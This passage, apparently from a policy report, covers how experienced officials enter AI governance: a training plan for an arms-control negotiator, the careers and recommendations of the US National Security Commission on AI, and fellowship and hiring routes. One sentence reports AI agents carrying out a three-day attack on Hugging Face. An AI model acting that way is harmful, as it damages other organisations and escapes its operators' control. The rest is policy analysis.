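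| 10–11 | A current policy task | 16 | 3 | A draft inspection clause |
| 12 | Test of competence | 8 | 1 | A critique of an evaluation report |
| Total | | 96 | 20 | |

The plan takes eight hours a week, a fifth of a normal working week. The partner should be an engineer who has run evaluations and does not report to the recruit, so that he can tell her when she is wrong. He might need another ten hours to prepare for his 20. If the think tank cannot spare anyone for 30 hours, it could pay an outside engineer.

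For the first six weeks, she could use *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a Stanford syllabus (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025). Its technical readings range from a three-page explainer, which she can start with, to a 75-page account of how ChatGPT works. Its class on evaluations covers data contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. BlueDot Impact's course also starts with evaluating claims and reading system cards, the reports that companies publish about their models (*Power, Windows, and Dependencies*). For the disputes about risk, the Stanford course assigns both *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which rejects that picture.

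She could start with verification instead, where she would be confident and useful from the first day. But she might design inspections before learning what inspectors can observe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms-control inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check independently. AI has no equivalent method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens.

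By the seventh week, she should be able to divide the problem into parts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three goals: locating the computers used for AI, checking that known computers are not running a large training run, and confirming that evaluation results are authentic. Locating computers is closest to her old work, and authenticating evaluation results has no obvious nuclear counterpart.

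She can then compare methods using *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. One method in the paper on chip exports is to ask a buyer, at short notice, to send back randomly chosen chips. The negotiator might ask what happens if the buyer says the chips have broken.

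*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) connects this to the history she knows. Nuclear inspectors check that a country's declarations are both correct and complete, and completeness is harder to check if a country can hide a data centre. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows members to demand "challenge inspections", but none had taken place by 2021. Her draft clause should therefore address who would be willing to request an inspection, as well as who has the right to.

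For the final test, she gets a company's report on whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and writes two pages for a minister on what the report establishes. The checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) can serve as a marking scheme. It covers, for instance, which version of the model the company tested, whether safeguards were active, how many times the company ran the test, how well humans did and what result would have ruled the danger in or out.

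Suppose a report says that a model scored 45% on 200 questions, against 60% for human experts, and concludes that the model is not dangerous. The model refused 80 questions because its safeguards were on, and got 90 of the other 120 right, or 75%. The refused questions may have been harder, so it might not have scored 75% on all 200. But the report has not shown that the model is less knowledgeable than the experts, and someone who bypassed the safeguards might get much more help than the 45% score suggests. A recruit who misses this should not yet advise alone on evaluations.

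McCaslin and colleagues' checklist covers how well a company reports its tests, so a bad test with a thorough report could still score highly. The marker should also ask whether the test's questions resemble anything an attacker would need to do. *Audit Cards* (2025) adds questions about who carried out the evaluation, what access they had and who reviewed it. These would be useful for a second exercise, on METR's September 2026 summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

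The recruit should write a similar critique of a different report in her first week. Two engineers other than her partner can mark both critiques without knowing which she wrote first. If she has improved but still misses serious errors, the think tank can extend the training or keep a technical colleague on every file that involves evaluations. Extending the training makes sense if she will have to answer technical questions alone in meetings.

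### The review after six months

Six months is early to judge someone, given that the external hires in Bidwell's study had lower ratings for two years. But it may be too late to fix a problem found after two years, particularly if the decision she was hired to affect has passed. The think tank could use the first review to change her role or training, and wait until a year has passed to decide whether to keep her, unless something has gone badly wrong.

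One sign of failure is that the recruit lends the organisation her name but does not change any decisions. She appears on panels and meets ministers, but nobody can point to a draft that changed because of her. The reviewer should ask the officials she dealt with what they did differently, and compare successive drafts where possible. Influence often takes more than six months to become visible, so it means little if no law has changed by then. It is more worrying if she has not changed any of her colleagues' proposals either.

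An experienced recruit may also give her old field's answers to new questions. A negotiator, for example, might propose a nuclear-style inspectorate for every AI problem, even those with nothing physical to count. Her employer can check for this by asking which of her early ideas she has dropped and why. If she has dropped none in six months, she probably hasn't learned much. But some of her old answers may be right, and her younger colleagues may be too quick to dismiss them.

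An experienced recruit may leave a think tank within a year. If she leaves because nobody gave her real work, the think tank defined the role badly. If she leaves to run a government's AI negotiations, the think tank loses an employee but may gain more influence over the decision it wants to shape than if she had stayed. The exit interview should therefore record where she is going and what she could not get done.

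### Measuring what a hire changed

Training programmes often count how many participants find jobs in the field, but some would have found them anyway, and others may have taken a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled. The count also doesn't measure what participants did in those jobs.

Suppose a programme reports that 30 of its 40 participants now work in AI governance. If 22 of the 40 applicants who narrowly missed a place also found such work, the programme can claim credit for only about eight of the 30. With groups this small, even that difference might still be due to chance. The rejected applicants may also have been slightly weaker. A programme with more good applicants than places could avoid this second problem by drawing lots among those it rates about equally, then following both groups for two years.

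For a single employer, the relevant comparison is with what it would have done otherwise, such as hiring the runner-up, promoting someone or spending the salary on two graduates. Bidwell's study makes one such comparison, between two routes into similar jobs, but it relies on ratings and careers within a firm. An AI governance employer would also need to know whether a decision outside the organisation changed, and whether the recruit's old department made worse decisions after she left.

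For a rough comparison, the think tank can write down before the negotiator starts what it expects to happen without her, such as a one-in-five chance that inspections enter the government's position. If they do enter it, that is some evidence that she helped, but a change of minister could have produced the same result. If the think tank comments on many similar proposals, it could run a better test by choosing ten, giving her five at random and leaving the rest to existing staff. Outside readers who don't know which were hers would then score how far each final text moved towards the think tank's recommendations. Ten proposals are enough to detect only a very large effect, so several organisations would have to run the same test and pool their results.

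## The National Security Commission on AI as a way into the field

Temporary government bodies, as well as employers, can bring officials into AI policy. Between 2018 and 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) took dozens of people away from other work to study AI full time, and some have stayed in the field ever since. The commission's leaders cared most about keeping the United States ahead of China, so it is a better example of how to draw people into AI policy than of how to interest them in catastrophic risk.

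### The statute and the members

Congress created the commission in its annual defence authorisation act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The American Institute of Physics names Elise Stefanik, a Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on emerging threats, as the key lawmaker behind it.

The act gave the commissioners ten topics, which appear in planning documents that NSCAI (2020) released after a lawsuit. American competitiveness came first, ways to keep a technological advantage second, and the risks of military AI, including escalation, sixth. The ninth was how AI might evolve and how to manage it. The commissioners could have studied loss of control under that topic, but they were not required to. Two senators proposed a wider remit in the U.S. Senate's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018*, including data protection and workers who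 lose their jobs to AI, but neither topic is on the final list.

Senior Republicans and Democrats on six congressional committees chose 12 of the commission's 15 members, according to NSCAI. The secretary of defense chose two and the secretary of commerce one. Seven members came from technology companies or investment firms. They included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who became chairman, and senior executives of Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Four were former officials, including the vice chairman, Robert Work, who had been deputy secretary of defense. The other four came from universities and research institutes. The Microsoft and Google members were also well-known computer scientists, so these groups overlap.

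None of the 15 commissioners was a sitting member of Congress. Senator Mark Warner had nominated a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich, but Inside Defense reported that Warner withdrew the nomination and instead appointed Chris Darby, who ran an investment firm serving the intelligence agencies.

### How the commission turned officials into AI specialists

C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) takes its title from the commission's modest original budget and schedule, and answers "probably not". The commissioners held an orientation seminar on 11 March 2019, according to a press release in the court exhibits of EPIC (2020), the privacy group that sued the commission. They published an interim report that November and sent Congress recommendations in March and July 2020. They approved their final report at a public meeting on 1 March 2021, five months later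 than first planned. The commission closed on 1 October 2021.

For a member of staff, the process worked roughly like this:

1. Her agency lent her to the commission, or she left another job to join it.
2. She worked on AI full time, with no other duties.
3. She met engineers, company executives, academics and officials from other agencies, often in classified briefings.
4. She helped write recommendations, some of them as draft laws.
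5. When the commission closed, she went back to her agency or found a new job, with published work and a set of contacts in AI policy.

Good evidence supports the first four steps. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari thanks departments for lending civilian and military personnel and says many full-time staff stepped away from important jobs. He also describes meetings with hundreds of people from companies, universities, civil society and government. Newsio reports that the panel drafted legislation that later became law. The fifth step is harder to document because it requires following people after they left the commission.

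NSCAI's *Staff List* names 44 staff, 29 of them in research and analysis. Three have military ranks: an Army lieutenant colonel, a Navy captain and an Air Force colonel. The list does not distinguish civilians on loan from those the commission hired. It also names 23 interns, so the commission also gave new entrants a start. Some of the commission's outside contributors, such as Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the study of cadets and AI advice, already had expertise when they began contributing.

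A year of full-time work is about 1,800 hours, nearly 20 times the hours in the 12-week plan for the arms-control negotiator. It also gives people a record of having worked on the subject under someone other employers know, which a course can't. But the staff studied the AI of 2019 and 2020, so most of what they learned about models is now out of date.

### Where some of them went

| Person | Before | At the commission | After |
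|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt | Chief executive of Google, 2001–11; chaired a Pentagon advisory board from 2016 | Chairman | Founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in October 2021 and chairs it |
| Robert Work | Deputy secretary of defense, 2014–17 | Vice chairman | Co-chair of SCSP at its launch in 2021; sits on its board |
| Jason Matheny | Worked on existential risk at Oxford; ran the intelligence community's research agency until 2018 | Commissioner; founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019 | White House adviser from 2021; chief executive of RAND from July 2022 |
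| Andy Jassy | Chief executive of Amazon's cloud business from 2016 | Commissioner | Chief executive of Amazon from July 2021 |
| Ylli Bajraktari | Pentagon official, then chief of staff to the national security adviser | Executive director, 2019–21 | Chief executive of SCSP since 2021 |
| Chelsea Holt | Worked for the president of Texas A&M University | Special assistant, until 2021 | Senior director for marketing and innovation at SCSP |

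These six were picked because their public biographies cover their work before and after the commission. This is a poor way to pick a sample because it favours famous people and those who joined the commission's successor. None of the six was a serving officer lent to the commission by the armed forces.

A list like this also can't show what people would have done without the commission. Matheny had worked on existential risk long before Congress created it. Schmidt was already advising the Pentagon on technology, and Jassy rose within Amazon. The commission more plausibly changed the careers of Bajraktari and Holt, who had not specialised in AI, but they might have moved into the field anyway, since interest in AI was growing quickly in Washington.

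Four of the six went to SCSP, a think tank on technology and national security that Schmidt launched in the month the commission closed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it was a company within his family's non-profit, and its spokesperson was Tara Rigler, who had been the commission's communications director. Its board includes Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who had put Schmidt on the commission. Staff who wanted to could therefore continue the same work immediately, for people they knew, without persuading a new employer that their experience was relevant. SCSP has also recruited from elsewhere, including CSET.

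The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, which is highly critical of Schmidt, claims that he moved most of the commission's staff to SCSP. If so, at least 23 of the 44 went there. That would be an impressive number to keep in the field, but many would have stayed with the same chairman and much the same agenda.

A more informative study would trace all 44 and compare them with colleagues of the same rank whom the agencies didn't lend. It should also count people who went back to their old departments. A colonel who returns to the Air Force and writes its testing rules may have more influence on AI than one who joins a think tank, but wouldn't appear on a list of people who "moved into AI governance".

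### What the final report recommended

The commission wrote a lot about recruitment, but mainly about bringing technologists into government. The sixth chapter of its final report, which NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government* summarises, calls the shortage of technologists the greatest obstacle to making the Defense Department and intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025. The commission blamed low salaries, slow hiring and slow security clearances. It thought an even bigger problem was that technical people doubted, often rightly, that they could do meaningful work in government with modern tools.

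The commission proposed a Digital Corps in each large department, modelled on the Army's Medical Corps, with its own promotion rules so that a good programmer could be promoted without becoming a manager. A civilian reserve would let people from companies work for the government for at least 38 days a year. A new university, modelled on the military academies, would train civilian technologists for all departments. The commission also wanted more temporary placements from outside organisations.

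These proposals offer little direct help to a diplomat who wants to work on AI. The chapter calls for well-informed leaders, some with technical skills, and technologists inside a department could help its officials learn. But the chapter's main proposals don't include the commission's own way of training officials, which was to take them out of their jobs and surround them with experts.

Competition with China dominates how the commission's leaders presented the report. *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, the opening statement by Schmidt and Work, uses "compete", "competition" and related words 17 times and names China four times. It warns about AI-enabled disinformation, cyberattacks and armed drones, but doesn't mention human extinction or AI systems escaping human control.

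The letter is a small part of a report of more than 700 pages, and is better evidence of what the two men wanted politicians to notice than of everything the commission considered. The full report does deal with some catastrophic risks. For example, the commission recommended that the United States affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It also asked for risk assessments of government AI, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) describes these as part of an effort to protect privacy, civil liberties and civil rights.

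The commission did its work before ChatGPT was released, when few officials thought an AI system might soon act on its own. Critics of securitization (treating an issue as a security threat that calls for exceptional measures) could reasonably answer that a commission with this mandate would have focused on rivalry between states whenever it worked.

### How many recommendations became law

Congress adopted some of the recommendations, but the published counts are unreliable. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that they were included in "over 190 laws" in 2021 alone. That can't be right, because Congress passed fewer than 100 laws on all subjects that year. The number may refer to individual provisions or recommendations.

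A much lower figure, about 20% by December 2024, also circulates, with a citation to a report by the House of Representatives' AI task force. That figure includes executive branch action, so the share that became law would be lower still. CNAS (2021) says only that "many" had become law. Vote Smart reproduces an announcement that a House committee had adopted 11 amendments based on the commission's work, but committee approval alone did not make them law.

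Some of the difference probably comes from what people count. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the same defence act to study cyberattacks, is an example. *Recipe for Success* (2025), published by FDD, the think tank that houses that commission's successor, reports that the government had carried out 22% of its recommendations within a year and 58% after two years, but the 58% includes recommendations that were only partly implemented. FDD also cites the political scientist Jordan Tama, who studied 51 national security commissions and found that those not prompted by a crisis generally had about 31% of their recommendations fully adopted. If the 20% figure is sound, NSCAI did somewhat worse than that, though the definitions may not match.

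According to Stanford HAI, the 2022 defence act required the Pentagon to report whether it would implement each recommendation, and to give its reasons if it would not. Someone could use those reports to make a proper count for the Pentagon.

### Commercial interests and closed meetings

The Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that the commission included executives of companies such as Google, Oracle and Amazon, which regularly compete for defence contracts and stood to profit from more government spending on AI. The journalist Simonite (2021) raised the same concern in *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech*. According to CompTIA's copy of his article, one of these defence contracts, for cloud computing, was worth $10 billion. Schmidt stayed on the board of Google's parent company until 2019 and invested in Rebellion Defense, a Pentagon contractor.

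Schmidt and Work's letter offers a partial reply. They say the business leaders were the members most frustrated by slow progress in government, because they knew large institutions could adopt AI. In 2019 it would have been hard to find people who had run large AI projects but had no financial interest in AI. Simonite also quotes Martijn Rasser of CNAS, who praised the commission's "concrete, strategic plan", but Work was at CNAS when he joined the commission, so the praise is not entirely independent.

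The commission's advice on talent is better evidence in its favour. It rejected the view that government should outsource all AI development, and warned that agencies which rely only on contractors lose the ability to judge what they are buying. A group that cared only about winning contracts is unlikely to have written that. Still, the commission also wanted government programmers to have tools as good as those in the private sector, and the government would have to buy those tools from someone. A member's financial stake does not prove that they broke a rule or gave bad advice. Another commission could reduce suspicion by publishing members' investments and keeping them out of decisions that affect their own companies.

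The second complaint, about secrecy, went to court. EPIC asked for the commission's records, and its *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019), filed in September 2019, sought those records and public access to the meetings. The government argued that the commission was exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request an agency's records. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected this argument in December, as EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019) recounts. In June 2020 he ruled that the commission also had to hold open meetings and publish its records. Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020) reports that he ruled this way because the members were not federal employees.

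The commission held its first public plenary meeting on 20 July 2020, 16 months after the orientation seminar and about seven months before it approved the final report. By then it had already produced its interim report and first recommendations. The two sides settled the case in July 2021.

The commission did not need to close every plenary, though some secrecy is plausibly defensible because its staff received classified briefings and officials may speak more frankly in private. Closed meetings also affect recruitment, because the people who become known through a commission are those its leaders already thought of inviting. In this case, critics of the defence industry had little chance of being invited.

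### What another commission would need

FDD's advice is about getting a commission's recommendations adopted, and it comes from interviews with the Solarium commission's members and staff, who naturally think well of the commission. Recruitment has different requirements. A commission succeeds at it if many of its staff keep working on AI afterwards instead of returning to their old subjects, whether or not it changes any laws.

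To repeat NSCAI's effect on careers, a new body would have to take people out of their normal jobs. The Pentagon's new AI Futures Steering Committee probably won't do this. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, names members including the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chiefs of the armed services, who all have large organisations to run. They may make better decisions about advanced AI than NSCAI could, because they have the authority to carry them out. Few of them are likely to become AI specialists, but staff they assign to the committee full time might.

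Commission staff also need somewhere to continue the work after a commission closes. SCSP had a wealthy founder who wanted the work to continue, and FDD gave the Solarium commission's former executive director a place to run a smaller successor. Without such funding, most staff on loan would presumably return to their agencies. Before a commission closes, a foundation that wants more experienced recruits in the field could offer to fund the commission's best staff for another two years of work.

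Political support also matters for careers, because a report that Congress ignores does little for its contributors' reputations. No legislators sat on NSCAI, but Stefanik and the Democrat Jim Langevin, who led the relevant House subcommittee, had helped create it and then put its proposals into defence bills, according to MeriTalk. The Solarium commission had four members of Congress, including Langevin, and FDD's interviewees considered this a big advantage. Congress has since followed that example with the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB). NSCEB's *About the Commissioners* lists four legislators among its 11 members.

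The Solarium staff also benefited from what one of them called an "unusual blank page", because few people in Congress had fixed opinions about cybersecurity. Companies, unions, the White House and campaigners now all have positions on AI, so a new commission would find it harder to agree on anything specific.

If the sponsors of a future commission wanted to recruit people to work on catastrophic risk, they would have to put the subject in the statute. They could require the commission to assess how an AI system might escape its operators' control, and to include members who have tested frontier models. Otherwise the staff would probably spend their time on procurement and China, because those would be the subjects in their mandate.

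Speed is also a problem. NSCAI took 19 months from the signing of the act to its first recommendations and more than 30 to its final report. If Congress created a similar body in December 2026 and it worked at the same pace, its first recommendations would arrive in July 2028, at about Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, and its final report in mid-2029. Part of NSCAI's delay was avoidable, since seven months passed before its members held their orientation seminar. Mark Montgomery, who ran the Solarium staff, told FDD that a shocking number of commissions spend 12 to 18 months on what should take two. He recommended hiring a chief of staff from government who already knows how to get offices, computers and people on loan.

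## Fellowships and placements for mid-career and senior people

A fellowship can pay someone to work on AI full time among people who know the subject, as the National Security Commission on AI did for its staff. Several programmes now accept people with long careers, but the best-paid places go mainly to those who already understand a technology or its security risks. A diplomat who is new to AI will usually have to accept a shorter placement and less money.

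### The main programmes

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, places experts on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. The 2027 Horizon Fellowship is the first to include a senior level, according to the call for applications in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Senior fellows typically need at least 12 years of full-time work, including extensive leadership experience, and Horizon expects them to lead projects and advise senior decision-makers. Applicants don't need policy experience, but competitive ones generally know a technology well, even if they learned about it through serious independent study.

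In mid-2026 Horizon opened a second scheme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for people who can be useful in a federal office from their first day. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) gives its terms.

TechCongress, another non-profit, sends technologists to work for members of Congress and committees. According to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*, people from the public sector can apply if they understand highly technical concepts and can explain them to people who don't. Few career diplomats would meet that requirement, though a military cyber officer might.

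Two research organisations offer three-month fellowships that suit career changers. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* invites experienced professionals from neighbouring fields to work in Washington on a research project of their choice. Staff in government offices may be able to do it part-time, so an official could try AI policy without resigning. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expects no technical expertise. Its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* includes an "applied" track for people from government and similar fields who would rather run a workshop or help assess grant applications than write a paper.

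| Programme | Experience | Length | Pay | Host | Who pays | Size and reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship, senior level | Typically 12+ years | 12 months, renewable once | $190,000+ a year | Agency, Congress or think tank | Horizon | First senior cohort starts in 2027 |
| Horizon Fellowship, middle level | 3+ years or a PhD | 12 months, renewable once | $130,000 a year | Agency, Congress or think tank | Horizon | Over 90% of all alumni went on to full-time policy or government jobs |
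| AI Rapid Response, senior track | Typically 10–15+ years | Not specified | From $250,000 a year | Executive branch office | Presumably Horizon | First call closed in July 2026 |
| TechCongress, senior level | 8+ years | 12 months, plus an optional 13th | About $96,700 a year | Congress | TechCongress | 15 fellows in 2026 across both levels; all 95 fellows to date found a host |
| GovAI DC fellowship | No minimum | 3 months | $21,000 in total | GovAI | GovAI | Alumni in government, think tanks and AI companies; no rate given |
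| IAPS fellowship, senior level | No fixed minimum | 3 months, extendable | $24,000 in total, plus $3,000 in Washington or London | IAPS or a partner | IAPS | Up to 45 places in 2027 across both levels |

TechCongress' *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists the stipend as $96,750, while TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs* lists it as $96,720 for 2026. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* gives the size of the 2026 cohort.

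The three-month stipends work out to $84,000 to $96,000 a year, but a recruit who leaves a secure job for one has no guarantee of work when it ends. More than half of the last IAPS cohort extended their stay by four to 12 weeks. Horizon also runs a virtual programme from September to May for people between careers. According to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), it suits, among others, mid-career people who need money and contacts for a transition of three to 12 months, and experienced policy professionals who have recently become interested in AI.

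The fellowship best suited to a diplomat or officer with no background in AI comes from the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, and the Future of Life Institute. MyCVCreator's *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship* says it is for people with roughly ten or more years' experience in fields such as diplomacy and defence, and that knowledge of AI is useful but not necessary. FAS's *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* pays $5,000 for five months of part-time work on getting a policy idea adopted, which someone could combine with another job.

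Experienced people use these programmes. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 fellows, ten of them senior. Nine of those ten had worked in government, the armed forces, diplomacy or elected politics. One fellow, Yvette Bourcicot, had been a senior Army official responsible for personnel policy and had earlier represented the United States in weapons policy negotiations at the United Nations. During her fellowship she supported the implementation of state AI safety laws and brought senior people together to work on verification. Her background is closer than Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's to that of the former arms-control negotiator a think tank might want, although she has also worked for Facebook and Airbnb.

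Most of the senior fellows, however, already had experience in AI. Bourcicot had co-written the Pentagon's first governance framework for AI-enabled weapons. Calvin Duff had built neural networks at NASA before spending a decade in the British Foreign Office, and had just finished a GovAI fellowship. Ben Carroll already worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. So a fellowship may be someone's second or third step into the field, and two programmes can each count the same person as a success.

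### From application to desk

The application deadline for the senior level of the Horizon Fellowship is 30 August 2026. An applicant, such as an official who has spent 15 years enforcing export controls, would answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and take a short paid work test. Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November.

From January to March 2027 she would train remotely and part-time while keeping her job. The training lasts ten weeks, according to Rutgers. Horizon teaches fellows how the federal government works and how to write memos, which she already knows. Its published curriculum covers policy rather than how AI models work, so she might get more from the closing weekend in Washington, when fellows meet dozens of technology specialists. In April and May she would decide which offices to approach, and Horizon would make introductions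 and help her prepare for interviews. Most fellows receive several offers. She would probably start in the summer. Horizon would pay her, and the host office would direct her work.

The process takes about ten months from the application deadline to the first day of work. In the earlier model with invented figures, a ten-month wait before the senior hire starts would lower her score from 2.7 to 2.3. Her score would fall by less if she used the wait to learn about AI, but she would have to organise most of that herself.

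TechCongress selects fellows before finding them a congressional office. Selection takes eight to ten weeks. Fellows start in January with three weeks of training in how Congress works and meetings with policy specialists. They then spend about three weeks meeting offices that might host them, and should start work in one by mid-February. Committees that handle classified material may be reluctant to take a fellow without a clearance.

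### The Rapid Response Fellowship

Ten months is too long for an agency that has just received an urgent task. In mid-2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security, together with a memorandum on AI in the national security agencies known as NSPM-11. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* sets out who received which job:

- The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse that works with companies to find flaws in software and decide which fixes to distribute first.
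- The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of their cyber abilities.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, helps lead the design of that test and issues binding security orders to other agencies.
- The Energy Department supports secure computing facilities, and the Defense Department reviews its rules on autonomous weapons.

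Some of these agencies had at most a handful of people working on AI. CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the order's drafting, had a few dozen staff and had recently lost some of its AI staff. The Treasury had barely been involved in AI policy six months earlier. CAISI had the most relevant experience testing models but received only a consulting role.

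Horizon announced the Rapid Response Fellowship in the same month as the order, with an application deadline of 22 July. The regular fellowship helps people start a career in public service, whereas this one is for people who need little preparation, and former government staff are encouraged to apply. Fellows work only in the executive branch and must be US citizens. Relevant backgrounds include intelligence analysis, national security policy, US–China policy, cybersecurity and machine learning. Ogar puts the salary at $170,000 to $200,000 or more for people with two to six years' experience. The senior track starts at $250,000, about a third more than the minimum for senior fellows in the regular programme.

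Horizon prefers applicants who hold or have held a security clearance, because several host offices require one. A full clearance for intelligence work can take a year or more, so a recently retired intelligence officer may have an advantage that an AI engineer cannot quickly acquire. Some work at CAISI, the Energy Department and the Treasury is unclassified, so the engineer could start there.

The call doesn't give a cohort size or a date by which fellows should start work, so outsiders have no target against which to judge Horizon. They could judge whether the fellowship placed people quickly from the number of fellows at work by the end of 2026, the offices that took them and the time from application to first day. Whether any fellows went to CISA would matter most, because the gap between duties and staff looks widest there.

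In 2024, TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship* similarly offered mid- to late-career technologists a year in a federal agency, helping to carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. WISP's *The AI Safety Fellowship*, a job-board notice for what appears to be the same scheme, lists a stipend of $190,000. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the planned year was half over. Fellows who join an agency to carry out one president's order can lose that work as soon as the next president revokes the order, and the Rapid Response fellows run the same risk.

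### How an outside body can pay someone in government

A criminal statute generally bars outsiders from paying federal officials for their government work, so a programme has to use an arrangement the law permits.

Placements at federal agencies are usually IPA assignments, temporary postings under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 in which the person stays employed by an outside organisation. That employer can be a university, a non-profit or a federally funded research centre, but not a company, and it must have employed the person for at least 90 days before the assignment starts. The agency and the employer negotiate who pays, and the agency may cover all of the cost or none of it. A foundation can cover the employer's share.

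An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency and the lending organization can extend it by up to two more. The person on loan can run a project and set its deadlines but cannot formally supervise federal employees, which is a limitation for someone who used to run a department. They generally have to follow the same ethics rules as federal staff, including the restrictions that apply after leaving. The assignment ends if they stop working for the lending organization. The paperwork typically takes three to six months, so someone matched in May might not start until the autumn.

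Under House and Senate ethics rules, congressional offices take fellows who work much like other staff but whose stipends come from an outside organisation such as TechCongress. APSA's *Prospective Fellow Resources* describes another route for serving officials, a fellowship run by the American Political Science Association that has included federal employees since the 1960s. An agency can nominate up to three people a year at grade GS-13 (upper-middle rank) or above. It sponsors those who get in, so they can learn how Congress handles AI without giving up their jobs.

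Agencies can also appoint outsiders directly for a limited time. An expert or consultant can come from anywhere, including an AI company, and can give up the government salary and keep being paid by their usual employer. They can't do work that the agency's regular staff already do. Schedule A, another set of hiring powers, allows a wider range of work, but the government has to pay the whole salary.

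### How quickly the government can bring people in

In November 2025, O'Brien and colleagues published a study of how the government could bring in AI specialists during a crisis. They interviewed people in government, companies, universities and non-profits to find out where the expertise was. They then compared the faster legal routes into government by whom an agency can hire, how long it takes, who pays, what work the person may do and whose financial interests create conflicts of interest. They considered only US citizens.

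Even the faster routes routinely take three to six months. Getting a Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material takes six months to more than a year. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 lasted three days. If a similar attack hit a power company, an expert whose paperwork began when the attack started would probably arrive long after it ended.

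The study's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve of experts with security clearances, who would train together and keep their ordinary jobs until a crisis. They would then serve for short periods as "special government employees", a status with lighter conflict-of-interest rules for people who work for the government on a limited number of days a year. Their pay and job protection would be similar to those of military reservists. The 2026 memorandum ordered the federal personnel office to create something like this, an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", though the idea may not have come from the study.

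A cheaper proposal is for agencies to arrange contracts before they need them. An agency could keep an expert on a "zero-hour" contract, under which she works only when called. It could also sign a broad agreement with several firms and send them orders at short notice. Federal conflict-of-interest rules are less strict for contractors than for employees, which makes it easier to use people from AI companies. But an engineer who owns shares in one company could still be tempted to judge it too leniently, or its rival too harshly. Broad agreements also take a long time to set up, so an agency would have to start before a crisis.

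The study did not test any of these mechanisms. Its hiring times describe normal conditions, and a president might bring people in faster in an emergency by overriding objections or relying on contractors. IAPS, which co-wrote the study, also trains people for government AI work and benefits if officials accept that there is a shortage. The proposals are mainly about technical experts. A former negotiator would fit at most one of the study's eight categories of talent, the one that covers risk governance.

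### The pay gap

An agency that appoints an expert or consultant can pay at most the top base rate on the main federal scale, about $163,000 a year in 2025. The senior track of the Rapid Response Fellowship starts $87,000 higher. Regular staff in Washington also receive a supplement for the cost of living there, which narrows the pay gap between them and fellows, but the remaining gap could still cause resentment.

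For engineers, even $250,000 may be a pay cut. AI companies often pay partly in shares, which an engineer might also have to sell before working on AI policy. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that people will do this for a placement of a few weeks. A former official who has spent 20 years on the federal pay scale would get a rise from either of Horizon's senior schemes and may have no shares to sell. A programme that wants former officials could therefore probably pay less than one that wants engineers, and perhaps take more people. The TechCongress stipend, however, is much lower than the top federal rate and would be a large cut for a senior official.

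### Who pays for the fellows

Since 2023, journalists have objected that fellows whose salaries come from one philanthropic network help shape AI policy in Congress. The network is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many effective altruists fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* made the same objection after Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips.

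Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow. Horizon had received $2.9 million in startup funding from Open Philanthropy, which is funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Many effective altruists support export controls on chips. The Examiner also found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's website mention work on export controls, one at a House committee and one at the agency that administers the controls. Both received offers to stay in government. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called such arrangements a conflict of interest.

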